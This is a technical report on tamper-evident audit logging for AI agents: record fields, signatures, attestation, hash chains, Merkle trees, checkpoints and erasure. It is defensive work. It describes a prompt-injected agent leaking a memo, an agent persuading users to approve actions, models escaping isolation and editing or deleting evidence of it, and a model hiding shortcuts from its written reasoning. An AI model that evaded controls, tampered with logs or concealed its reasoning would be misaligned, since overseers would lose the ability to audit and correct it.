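Designers often leave difficult cases to a person. Meta's rule does so when a task needs all three powers, and CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a sensitive step instead of blocking it, according to TechSpot. But people may approve by habit, as Claude Code's users seem to have done. Their high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably legitimate. Their declining attention is more worrying, since a person who has approved a hundred harmless emails may not look closely at the next one. Meta warns that users may end up "blindly confirming" a warning, and Jing warns that an agent could persuade them, but neither measured how often people approve something harmful.

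The wording of requests makes this worse. Zhou and colleagues give a Claude Code example in which one long line of code changes a setting, runs a test script and saves the output to a file. A user would have to work through the whole line to notice anything wrong. SEAgent has an "always allow" button that creates a permanent exception for the same flow of information, and this exception takes priority over other rules. With one hurried click, Alvarez could allow a flow that the firm's mandatory policy was supposed to block.

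The firm can reduce the number of requests by using fixed rules to decide the clear cases, so that Alvarez sees only the doubtful ones. It can also make each request more informative. SEAgent, for example, shows the route the information has taken when it prompts the user for a decision, which would let Alvarez see that the opposing party's PDF was involved before approving the email.

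## What an agent's record should contain and what a signature on it proves

Suppose a newspaper publishes the settlement memo, and the firm has to find out which agent sent the file, to whom, for which lawyer and with whose permission. It can do so only if software recorded those details when the agent acted. Outsiders will believe the firm's answer only if nobody could have altered the record since.

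### One email, field by field

Zhao wrote sample records for the document agent's emails in March 2026. The table uses the email sending Alvarez's summary to outside counsel and adds a policy decision and a result to Zhao's version of the agent's log.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Document agent, version 2.4.1 | Did the problem start with an update? |
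| Person represented | Alvarez | Whose authority was the agent using? |
| Tool | Email tool | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | Counsel's address and the attachment's hash | Who received which file? |
| Grant | g-5531, from the firm's authorisation server | Which permission covered the email? |
| Policy decision | Allowed under policy P-7, version 3 | Which rules were in force? |
| Result | Delivered | Did the email leave the firm? |
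| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 | Did the approval come first? |
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which entries in other logs concern this email? |

The firm should also log the version of the model, since Anthropic's outage agent began to act differently after a change of model alone.

Policy P-7 requires a person to approve a grant before the agent sends any attachment outside the firm. Two days later in Zhao's example, the agent sends an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a click on a confirmation button under Alvarez's account but no grant, and the authorisation server's complete log has no matching grant either, so the email broke the policy. If the agent's log didn't record recipients and grants, this email would look much like the one to counsel, because both involved the same agent, lawyer and tool.

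For a third email, the agent's entry has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, and the server has lost its log for that hour. Zhao classes this case as undecidable because a grant may have existed that no surviving record contains. Losing the log is itself a failure, but it does not prove that anyone broke the policy.

The log should also include refused requests. If the gateway blocks forty emails to a journalist before the agent finds another way to send the memo, those refusals may be the firm's best evidence of when the trouble began.

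### AIMS and the Agent Audit Trail

No finished standard specifies which fields a company should record for an agent. AIMS, the working-group draft described earlier, lists minimum audit fields, but only companies that choose to implement the draft have to record them.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed format but has weaker standing than AIMS. The IETF listed the first version, from March, as an individual submission, which anyone may make, and no working group backed it. The August revision expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

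| Field | AIMS minimum | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Agent only | Both, and optionally the model |
| Person represented | Yes, if the agent acts for someone | No field |
| Tool | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | The action requested, without details such as the recipient | A hash of them |
| Grant | Not listed | Optionally, the type of credential |
| Policy decision | Yes | Yes |
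| Result | Not listed | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation identifier | Yes | Its own record and session identifiers |

Kasselman and colleagues also require the record to include any security assessment that influenced the decision, such as a warning about the harness's server, and any later revocation with its cause. But a record could meet all their minimum requirements and still not show that the memo went to a journalist. Zhao suggests adding the arguments that determine an action's effect. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), another individual draft, addresses the same gap with a signed record that commits to the exact request that was authorised and a companion record that commits to the request the agent then sent.

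Under Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, a log may contain only hashes of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool arguments, so a thief who copies the log learns little about the firm's clients. An auditor can check an email they already have against its hash, but cannot search the log for every email sent outside the firm. Sharif lets companies keep the original data in a separate store with its own access controls, linked to the log by the record's identifier. The firm would need that store to investigate a leak. It should keep working credentials out of both the log and the store, since anyone who can read a token there could use it.

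Sharif's Agent Audit Trail handles the timing of records better than AIMS does. A log written only after an action cannot show that anything checked the action beforehand, so Sharif requires software to record a refusal before the action would have run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the Agent Audit Trail requires two records of any action that changes something outside the agent, one of the decision and one of the result.

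The draft's rule on deletion is weaker. When someone exercises their right to erasure under EU data protection law, the company replaces the record with a stub that keeps the original time, identifier and hash. The draft does not require a new signature on the stub, so an intruder who can write to the log could erase an incriminating record and give data protection as the reason. An auditor would notice that a record was missing but could not recover its contents. The company can guard against this by requiring a separately signed approval for every deletion.

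### Signing a record

In signed telemetry, the component that emits each record, or batch of records, adds a digital signature to it. Sharif's procedure for a single record has six steps.

1. The software fills in every field except the signature.
2. It arranges the fields in a standard order and format. Without this step, two programs could store the same record differently and get different hashes.
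3. It hashes the result with SHA-256.
4. It signs the hash with a private key.
5. It encodes the signature as text, in a format called Base64url.
6. It adds the encoded signature to the record.

To verify the record, an auditor removes the signature, repeats the second and third steps, and uses the public key to check the signature against the new hash. If an intruder replaces the press address in the email's record with counsel's, the hash changes and the check fails. The intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered record without the private key.

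The intruder could still copy a signed record and insert it again as evidence of a second email. Both copies would pass the signature check, so the auditor also has to look for repeated identifiers. Deleting a whole record leaves the signatures on the others valid, which is why log designers also link records with hashes.

### Who holds the signing key

The model should never hold the signing key, because a key leaked through a prompt injection would let anyone who obtained it write records in the agent's name. AIMS already keeps credentials away from models.

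The harness is the most convenient place for it, because the harness handles the prompt, the model's output and every tool call. But a firm that assumes compromise has to expect an attacker to control the harness. That attacker could send the memo to a journalist and sign a record of an email to counsel. A signature from the harness mainly protects against people who alter the log afterwards, such as an administrator of the storage system. (A harness can also record falsehoods without being attacked.)

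If the mail gateway signs its own record, a hijacked agent cannot forge it. In Zhao's example, the gateway logs the address it delivered each email to and calculates the attachment's hash itself. It does not record which documents the agent read before writing the email, so the firm still needs the harness's log for that.

Sharif recommends an independent recorder with its own key for any agent whose identity an outside authority has certified. But the draft's instructions for signing and checking use the agent's key, so an auditor who followed them literally would reject a record that the gateway had correctly signed. A company that adopts the format should specify which key belongs to which recorder.

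Separate hardware can protect the key wherever the signing takes place. A hardware security module is a device that signs data on request and is designed never to release its key. An attacker who controls the harness from 10 to 12 March can therefore have false records signed only during that period. If the key were in a file, the attacker could copy it and go on signing false records for as long as the firm trusted the key.

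In either case the attacker can put a false date on a record. Sharif allows for this with an optional timestamp from an outside authority, which proves that a record existed by a certain time. The firm could then keep relying on any record timestamped before 10 March.

### What follows from a valid signature

A valid signature on a log record can seem to support four claims, but it supports only two of them.

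| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The named component signed the record. | Yes, while its key is safe | Only that component can use the key. |
| Nobody has changed the record since. | Yes, while its key is safe | Any change would alter the hash. |
| The record is true. | No | The component can sign a false statement. |
| The action was permitted. | No | Permission depends on the policy and the grant. |

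Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest, which is justified for detecting changes made after signing. An outsider still has to trust that whatever wrote the record wrote the truth. The usual way to reduce that reliance is to compare the record with one from another component.

The record of the email to the press address could carry a valid signature even if the firm never allowed the email, because the agent did log the click on the button. To decide whether the firm allowed it, the auditor has to find a grant, verify the authorisation server's signature on it and compare the grant's recipient, attachment and expiry time with the email. The server creates the permission by signing the grant, whereas a signed log entry only records what happened. Neither signature shows whether Alvarez understood the request. Zhao leaves that question, along with legal responsibility, outside what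 an auditor can settle from such records.

### Attestation

An attacker who replaces the harness with an altered copy can make the copy sign false records. Attestation counters this with signed evidence about the state of a machine. In its classic form, a chip hashes the software as the machine loads it and signs a report of the hashes with a key that the software cannot read. The report includes a random number supplied by the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old report. If the hashes match those of approved versions, the verifier knows which code the machine loaded.

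The law firm could use this to confirm that its server runs an unaltered harness before the authorisation server issues a grant. It would not detect a prompt injection in the opposing party's PDF, because the injection changes the model's input but not the software.

Li and colleagues extended attestation from code to behaviour in AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters, the shared machines that scientists use for large calculations. Each agent starts with a signed profile of what its task allows, including the files it may open, the addresses it may contact and the amount of data it may send. A collector outside the agent monitors the requests that the agent's processes make to the operating system. Every second, it signs a bundle containing the files accessed, the volume of data moved and a hash of the agent's process state. A central verifier compares the bundle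 with the profile and can slow, suspend or end the job. The verifier also sends random challenges so that a collector cannot delay its reports undetected.

On a real machine, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. The typical delay was half a second, because Li and colleagues launched each attack midway through the one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds. The median amount of data that left the machine before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is enough to leak a password but a negligible part of a scientific dataset. In a separate simulation, the system raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions.

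When Li and colleagues switched off a list of known injection patterns in the simulation, one of the four attacks escaped detection. An attacker could evade that list by rewording the injection. Detecting the other three attacks also depended on specialised checks, and a profile that covered only file paths caught none of them. Because the researchers tested only four attacks, all of their own design, the results cannot show how well AEGIS would do against an attacker who knows the profile.

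The evidence is also only as reliable as the collector. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without administrator rights on the cluster and never obtains the verifier's signing keys. Classic attestation could support the first assumption by confirming that nobody has replaced the collector. Even then, the system calls that AEGIS records would show that the law firm's agent had opened the memo and contacted the mail server, but the firm would still need the gateway's log to find out who received the email.

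### Logged reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can store that text with the tool calls. For the email to the press address, the reasoning might include a line about a letter asking for the memo to be forwarded, which would be a valuable lead to the PDF. If the reasoning mentioned only a routine update to counsel, the firm could conclude very little from it.

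The model's logged reasoning may differ from what caused its action, and training can widen the difference. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but those it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of cases. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the behaviour was improving.

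The size of the effect was measured in a single training run and may not apply to other models. Even at the lower figure, the model took some shortcuts without mentioning them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same reason applies to a company that trains its own agents, since such penalties may teach them to leave out the passages an investigator most needs.

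Logged reasoning is therefore much more useful for raising suspicion about an agent than for clearing it. A signature doesn't change this, because it can show that the text hasn't been altered but not that it accurately describes how the model made its decision. The Agent Audit Trail stores only an optional hash of the reasoning, so investigators would need to get the original text from elsewhere. If a company has to choose what to keep, tool calls and their results are stronger evidence of what happened than the reasoning is.

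### EU and ISO requirements

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
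- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- monitoring of the system's operation by the organisation that uses it

Article 19 adds that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports that they were postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes these as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU law already regulates (Annex I). An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under the 2027 date. The document agent, which summarises papers for a private firm, probably isn't high-risk.

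The Act lists specific log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 lists no required fields and does not mention signatures or protection against tampering. A log could comply with it without proving who received the memo.

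Companies should be careful with the legal claims in the Agent Audit Trail. Sharif gives the old starting date of August 2026 and says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the current text does not. The draft also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but it covers logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems.

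ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft in September 2026. Zhao cites an ISO record that places it from 28 August at stage 50.20, when national standards bodies vote on the final text. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act, so a company that follows the finished European standard can be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

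## How a log is made to reveal changes

An auditor who checks only signatures will not notice if an intruder has deleted the whole record of the email to the press address. Log designers therefore link the records with hashes, so that changing one record changes the hashes of all later ones, and give a summary of the log to someone who cannot edit the log.

Intruders and dishonest administrators have reasons to rewrite logs, and AI agents have now tried it too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got around their isolation controls during tests and reached other companies' systems. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

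### Why "immutable" is a vague word

A supplier that calls its log "immutable" could mean any of four things.

| Term | Meaning | At the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Programs that write to the log can add entries but not change old ones. | The harness cannot edit yesterday's entry, but an administrator with access to the file might. |
| Write-once | The storage refuses to alter or delete an entry until its retention period ends. | Nobody can remove the entry this year, but an entry that was false from the start stays false. |
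| Tamper-evident | An auditor can detect later changes. | An administrator can still delete the entry, but an auditor who checks will notice. |
| Tamper-proof | Nobody can change the log at all. | The firm would need special hardware and would have to trust it. |

Write-once storage and tamper evidence protect against different failures, so a firm may want both. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, write that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting a log entry. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, also consider it impractical to stop an untrusted log server from destroying its own records, and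 aim to detect the destruction reliably instead.

Some systems try to be tamper-proof. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that isolate the log with special processor features or send each entry to unerasable storage before the machine can continue. These designs slow a busy machine considerably, and ordinary cloud servers often lack the hardware they need.

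### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the log stores a hash with each record that covers both the record and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Since h(5) depends on h(4), h(4) on h(3) and so on, h(5) is a fingerprint of the whole log up to that point.

| Entry | Record | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the matter folder | h(1) = H(h(0), record 1) |
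| 2 | Agent reads the opposing party's PDF | h(2) = H(h(1), record 2) |
| 3 | Agent emails the memo to a press address | h(3) = H(h(2), record 3) |
| 4 | Agent saves a note | h(4) = H(h(3), record 4) |
| 5 | Agent emails the summary to counsel | h(5) = H(h(4), record 5) |

Suppose an intruder changes the press address in record 3 to counsel's. An auditor who recalculates h(3) gets a value that differs from the stored one and knows something is wrong. But the calculation involves no secret, so the intruder can also recalculate and replace h(3), h(4) and h(5), and the whole chain then passes the check.

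The auditor can catch this only with a copy of h(3), h(4) or h(5) from before the change, kept where the intruder couldn't reach it. A copy of h(2) would not help, because nothing before entry 3 has changed.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested two kinds of tampering on a logging system they built for agents. They first edited entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 without updating the later hashes. Checking the hashes revealed every edit except the one to the final entry, because no entry follows it. They then built alternative logs with consistent hashes, and checking the hashes revealed none of these ten attempts. Comparing the logs with summaries stored earlier on a public blockchain revealed all ten.

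Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway also keeps its decisions in a hash chain. Its verification function reports the first break and whether an entry is missing, altered or linked to the wrong predecessor. Kodathala acknowledges that someone with full access to the database could rewrite the entire chain, and that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal the rewrite.

### Keys that change with every entry

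A machine that is temporarily unable to contact others can protect its log with secret keys, but an intruder who takes over the machine gets the current key. To protect earlier entries, the machine can change the key after each entry and erase the old one. This gives the log forward integrity, meaning that an intruder cannot alter entries made before the break-in without detection. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for logs. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme combines the changing keys with a hash chain.

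1. The logging machine and a trusted server agree on a first key.
2. For each entry, the machine calculates the chain hash and then a message authentication code for that hash, using the current key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key.

Suppose the intruder breaks in after entry 5 and finds the sixth key. Hash functions can't be reversed, so the intruder cannot use it to recover the third key. The intruder can rewrite entry 3 and recalculate the chain, but cannot produce matching codes for the new hashes. The trusted server still has the first key, so it can derive the others and detect the mismatch.

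The machine must calculate the code and change the key before the intruder takes control. Many logging programs queue entries first, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can alter the queue during the delay. No key can protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine records.

The auditor also has to check every code. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 can obtain the fourth and fifth keys, and so can alter entry 3 and then write entries 4 and 5 with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey let a reviewer verify the log by asking the server about only the latest code. Ma and Tsudik show that this check would pass, and that the server would discover the change only later, when it received the log and checked each code in turn.

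They also describe a simpler attack, truncation, in which the intruder deletes the most recent entries. If the intruder removes entries 3 to 5, the codes for entries 1 and 2 remain valid, and the server cannot tell that the log was ever longer. The intruder can't write a new entry 3, because the third key is gone, but the lack of new entries could also mean that the agent has been idle. Schneier and Kelsey's design has the machine write a special last entry when it closes a log, so truncating a closed log is detectable. But an agent's log stays open while the agent is working, which is when an intruder is most likely to want to shorten it.

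In Ma and Tsudik's remedy, the machine merges each new code into a running total and erases the separate codes. To remove entries 3 to 5 without detection, the intruder would need the total as it stood after entry 2, which the machine has overwritten. However, a failed check shows only that something in the log has changed, not which entry. Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, therefore saves an encrypted copy of the running total from time to time, so that the auditor can identify the part of the log before the first change. Without encryption, an intruder could read an old total, put it back and delete all later entries.

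An intruder may also disguise a deletion as the result of a crash. When a machine crashes, it normally loses the newest log entries because it had not yet written them to disk. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) considers an attacker who removes entries and then crashes the machine on purpose. The paper's defence adds a second key that changes at random moments, which makes it harder to return the machine to a convincing earlier state. This defence requires a small protected memory for the keys.

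Schneier and Kelsey had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which connect to a trusted computer only occasionally. They note that a machine with a constant, reliable connection can avoid the problem by sending each entry to the trusted server at once. Companies usually run agents on machines with such a connection, so changing keys would matter mainly for entries the harness has not yet sent, for example during a network failure. The company still has to decide whether it can trust the people who run the receiving server.

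### Merkle trees

An auditor has to work through every entry to verify a hash chain. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the auditor can check one entry without seeing the others. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains this with four records. The log server hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), then hashes those two results. The resulting hash, called the root, changes if anyone alters any record.

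To prove that record 3 is in the log, the server supplies the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, combines that with the hash for records 1 and 2, and compares the final hash with the root. Two hashes are enough because the tree has two levels above the records. Each further level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so 20 levels cover 2^20, or 1,048,576, records. Proving that one record is among a million therefore takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

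Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, where a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core. If a court asks the law firm about a single email, the firm can hand over that record and a short proof without disclosing other clients' entries.

A second kind of proof shows that the server has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The server sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one for entry 3, one for entry 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged. Five hashes are only slightly fewer than one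 for each entry, but the proof grows slowly as the log gets longer.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that authenticate websites, uses Merkle trees on a large scale. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the log includes that certificate. Failure to provide the proof is evidence that the log is not operating correctly.

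The log reveals changes only if somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach argue that if whoever controls the log server knows nobody will audit an entry, they can alter it without being detected, so the log is not tamper-evident. The server could also keep two versions of the log, one for the firm and one for the auditor, each consistent with its own root. The auditor and the firm would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received.

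### Checkpoints and the exposure window

A checkpoint is a short cryptographic summary of a log at one moment, held by someone who does not control the log. It can be the latest hash of a chain or the root of a Merkle tree, usually with the number of entries and a signature. Mih (2026) calls the holder a witness in a draft standard for logs that companies keep on their own machines. The witness checks that each new checkpoint is consistent with the earlier ones and then keeps or countersigns it.

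A checkpoint doesn't protect entries written after it. Suppose the firm's agents produce 5 log entries a second, and the harness's server sends its auditor a checkpoint every 10 minutes. An intruder who takes over the server just before a checkpoint is due can remove up to 5 × 600 = 3,000 entries, and the auditor's last checkpoint will still match what remains. If the break-in comes at a random moment, the intruder can remove 1,500 entries on average.

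| Time between checkpoints | Most entries exposed | Checkpoints per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 144 |
| 1 minute | 300 | 1,440 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | 8,640 |

Even the shortest interval in the table needs only about 276 KB of storage, for 8,640 hashes of 32 bytes each. An agent can do a lot in ten minutes, so the firm has little reason to choose the longest interval if its auditor's system can receive checkpoints automatically. It could also take an extra checkpoint right after a risky action, such as sending an attachment outside the firm. For similar reasons, Brömme recommends anchoring high-impact events individually and routine messages in periodic batches.

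Checkpoints and changing keys work well together. With a plain hash chain, an intruder can rewrite or remove entries added since the last checkpoint undetected. If the server also changes its key with every entry and merges the codes, tampering with those entries makes the log fail the check, provided they were complete before the break-in.

Checkpoints can arrive late because the network is down or because someone wants more time to change entries undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator could delay them deliberately and that somebody outside has to watch for this. At the law firm, the auditor's system could raise an alarm if no checkpoint arrives for two minutes. Checkpoints also cannot restore lost entries. If an intruder erases the entire log, the auditor's hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it, so the firm needs a copy of the entries on another machine.

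### Whom each method requires one to trust

The firm can keep its checkpoints, or the log itself, in several places. These places differ mainly in whom an outsider would have to trust to accept the evidence.

| Method | How it works | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once cloud storage | The provider refuses changes until the retention period ends. | The provider, and whoever sets the retention rules |
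| Transparency log | A separate operator adds the checkpoint to a public Merkle tree. | The log's operator, or enough independent witnesses |
| Trusted timestamp | An authority signs the checkpoint's hash together with the time. | The authority and the safety of its key |
| Blockchain | Many computers keep copies of a shared ledger that includes the checkpoint. | The network's continued operation, and its refusal to reverse confirmed entries |

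Write-once storage is the only one of the four that can hold the full records and protect them from deletion. However, an outsider cannot directly verify that the storage refuses to delete them. Crosby and Wallach criticised write-only appliances on the same grounds, since their security depends on their operating correctly. The firm must also ensure that the harness's credentials cannot change the retention rules, and that no single administrator can shorten the retention period or close the account. A hash chain inside the storage, with checkpoints held elsewhere, lets an auditor verify what the provider returns.

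With a transparency log, the firm doesn't have to rely entirely on one operator. Sigsum, a design for such logs, assumes that no more than a set number of independent witnesses stop following the rules. Suppose a checkpoint needs signatures from four out of five witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An attacker who controlled the log would also have to corrupt at least three witnesses to get both versions signed.

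A trusted timestamp dates the checkpoint but does not prove that the firm had only one version of the log. A dishonest operator could have two versions timestamped every day and later produce whichever was more convenient, unless the timestamping authority or someone else kept a full list of the operator's submissions.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain because two companies in a dispute may not have agreed beforehand on a neutral party. If the law firm's agent hands a task to an agent at outside counsel's firm, and each firm later blames the other for a leak, neither would readily accept evidence from a server the other controls. Customers of cloud providers may have the same problem. Amazon's CloudTrail lets customers check its log files against signed summaries, but a customer in dispute with Amazon would be relying on Amazon's own evidence.

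Using a blockchain removes the need for prior agreement only about where the checkpoints are stored. Anyone checking the log must still know which blockchain account belongs to the firm, and Bindschaedler and colleagues have each operator publish this separately. The firm must also supply the records and the proofs, which are not on the blockchain. If it refuses, the person checking has only a 32-byte hash and cannot compare it with anything.

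A blockchain also does not reliably show the order of events. Brömme explains that when several agents submit checkpoints at once, their order on the ledger may depend on fees and network delays. The entries therefore have to be numbered in the log itself. A place on the ledger, like a signature, does not make a record true or an action authorised.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They think a transparency log or a timestamp may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have already agreed on an auditor. They recommend a public blockchain only when the parties have not agreed on anyone, a narrower case than the paper's emphasis on blockchains might suggest. The law firm could avoid using a blockchain by naming a timestamp authority in its contract with outside counsel.

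### The cost of Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that collects entries in batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes a checkpoint, a single hash covering both the new root and the previous published hash. They ran 100 transactions on a test network to measure how much computation each checkpoint needs, then estimated the price from assumed fees. The table gives the cost of protecting 100,000 entries on Ethereum itself and on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles the results on Ethereum.

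| Entries per checkpoint | Checkpoints | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The cost depends on the number of checkpoints, not the number of entries. The law firm's 144 checkpoints a day would cost about $0.33 on the layer-2 network and about $990 on Ethereum. The layer-2 network often also depends on a single operator, who decides which transactions go in and could delay a checkpoint. Users can bypass the operator by submitting directly to Ethereum, at Ethereum's prices. Fees and the price of ether fluctuate, so the ratio between the two columns is more informative than the exact sums.

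Recording an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds with all the protections and 20.3 microseconds as plain text. The protections also increased the entry's size from 272 to 512 bytes. Preparing a checkpoint took about 30 milliseconds, but only once per batch of 100. These delays are negligible next to a tool call, which may take seconds. Most of the measurements come from simulated agent activity on one computer. Five recorded runs of a real programming agent showed the same pattern, but they contained only 38 events in total.

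The prototype also stores each entry in fixed fields, such as the policy decision and the person who approved the action. In a test with a staged prompt injection, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only that entry. This result shows the value of structured records more than the value of tamper evidence, and an existing commercial logging system would probably have done better than the plain log.

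Bindschaedler and colleagues did not build versions with timestamps or transparency logs, so their experiments don't establish that a blockchain is worth its extra overhead.

### Nitro and lost entries

Logging speed matters much more when a company records the requests that agents' processes make to the operating system, as AEGIS does. A busy server can make these requests faster than a logging program can store them. The program then drops entries, and tamper evidence does not help with entries that never reached the log.

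Nitro runs inside the Linux kernel using eBPF, which lets small, pre-checked programs run there without changes to the operating system. It calculates the authentication code as soon as an event occurs and keeps a separate key for each processor core, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Zhao and colleagues compared it with three other systems on seven heavy workloads, including a simulated mail server.

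| System | Tamper-evident | Entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit with codes added | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

Nitro also ran 10 to 25 times faster than existing systems on these workloads, and 2 to 10 times faster on more ordinary ones such as web browsing. eAudit was not designed for cryptography, and the version with cryptography added made changes detectable but lost up to half of the entries. A company that buys a tamper-evident log should therefore test it at full load and count the entries that arrive.

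The workloads were meant to overwhelm the loggers, so these rates do not apply to normal operation. The law firm would not lose tool-call records this way at 5 entries a second. But an intruder who knew that a logger dropped entries under load might create that load deliberately.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with privacy law. Suppose the document agent's log contains the name and email address of a witness in one of the firm's cases, and the witness invokes the right to erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Deleting or editing those entries would break the hash chain, and write-once storage would block the change anyway.

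The usual technical way to erase personal data from a log is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key. Schneier and Kelsey's chain covers the encrypted form of each record so that a reviewer can verify the log without being able to read it. This also means the log can still be verified after the key is destroyed.

1. The firm creates a random key for the witness and keeps it outside the log.
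2. Before adding a record to the chain, the logging software encrypts the witness's details with that key. The chain hash covers the encrypted text.
3. When the firm accepts the erasure request, it destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups.
4. An auditor recalculates the chain. The encrypted text has not changed, so every hash still matches, but nobody can read the witness's details.

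The key has to be random, because software can recreate a key that it derived from another one. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. This lets the firm give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an entry's key does not erase the entry while the batch key survives. The same reasoning applies to the master secret, which can recreate the batch key. To erase one entry for good, the firm would have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt whatever else it still needed.

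Kodathala's aiAuthZ uses "crypto-erasure" for a different procedure that does not destroy a key. Once an entry passes its retention date, the gateway clears the encrypted contents from the database, marks the entry as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover a digest of the contents, not the encrypted text. But the gateway keeps the master key that encrypted the contents, so anyone with that key and an old backup could still read them. Destroying a key makes all copies of the data it encrypted unreadable at once, including any in write-once storage.

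Some information survives either procedure. Both aiAuthZ and Agent Flight Recorder keep a hash of the original contents. Someone who suspects an erased field contained a particular email address can hash that address in the same format and check whether the two hashes match. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before hashing, and destroying that value along with the key. Unencrypted fields such as the time, the tool and the identity of the person who gave the instruction also remain.

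It is unsettled whether data protection law accepts key destruction as erasure. Kodathala writes that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist, which is mathematically true. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and do not claim that the method satisfies the GDPR. They say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether anyone could link the remaining fields to a person. The law firm would be in a weak position on that last point if its log still showed, unencrypted, that the agent had opened a file named after the witness. It could improve its position by using random identifiers in the unencrypted fields and keeping the list that connects them to names in a separate store that allows deletion.

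The firm would also struggle to prove the erasure, because a log entry recording that it destroyed a key doesn't show that no copy exists. If the erased field was the recipient of an email, the firm could afterwards use the log to prove that the agent sent something at 10:02:14, but not to whom. Because the firm cannot undo the destruction of a key, it has to decide beforehand whether it still needs the record for an investigation.

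## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

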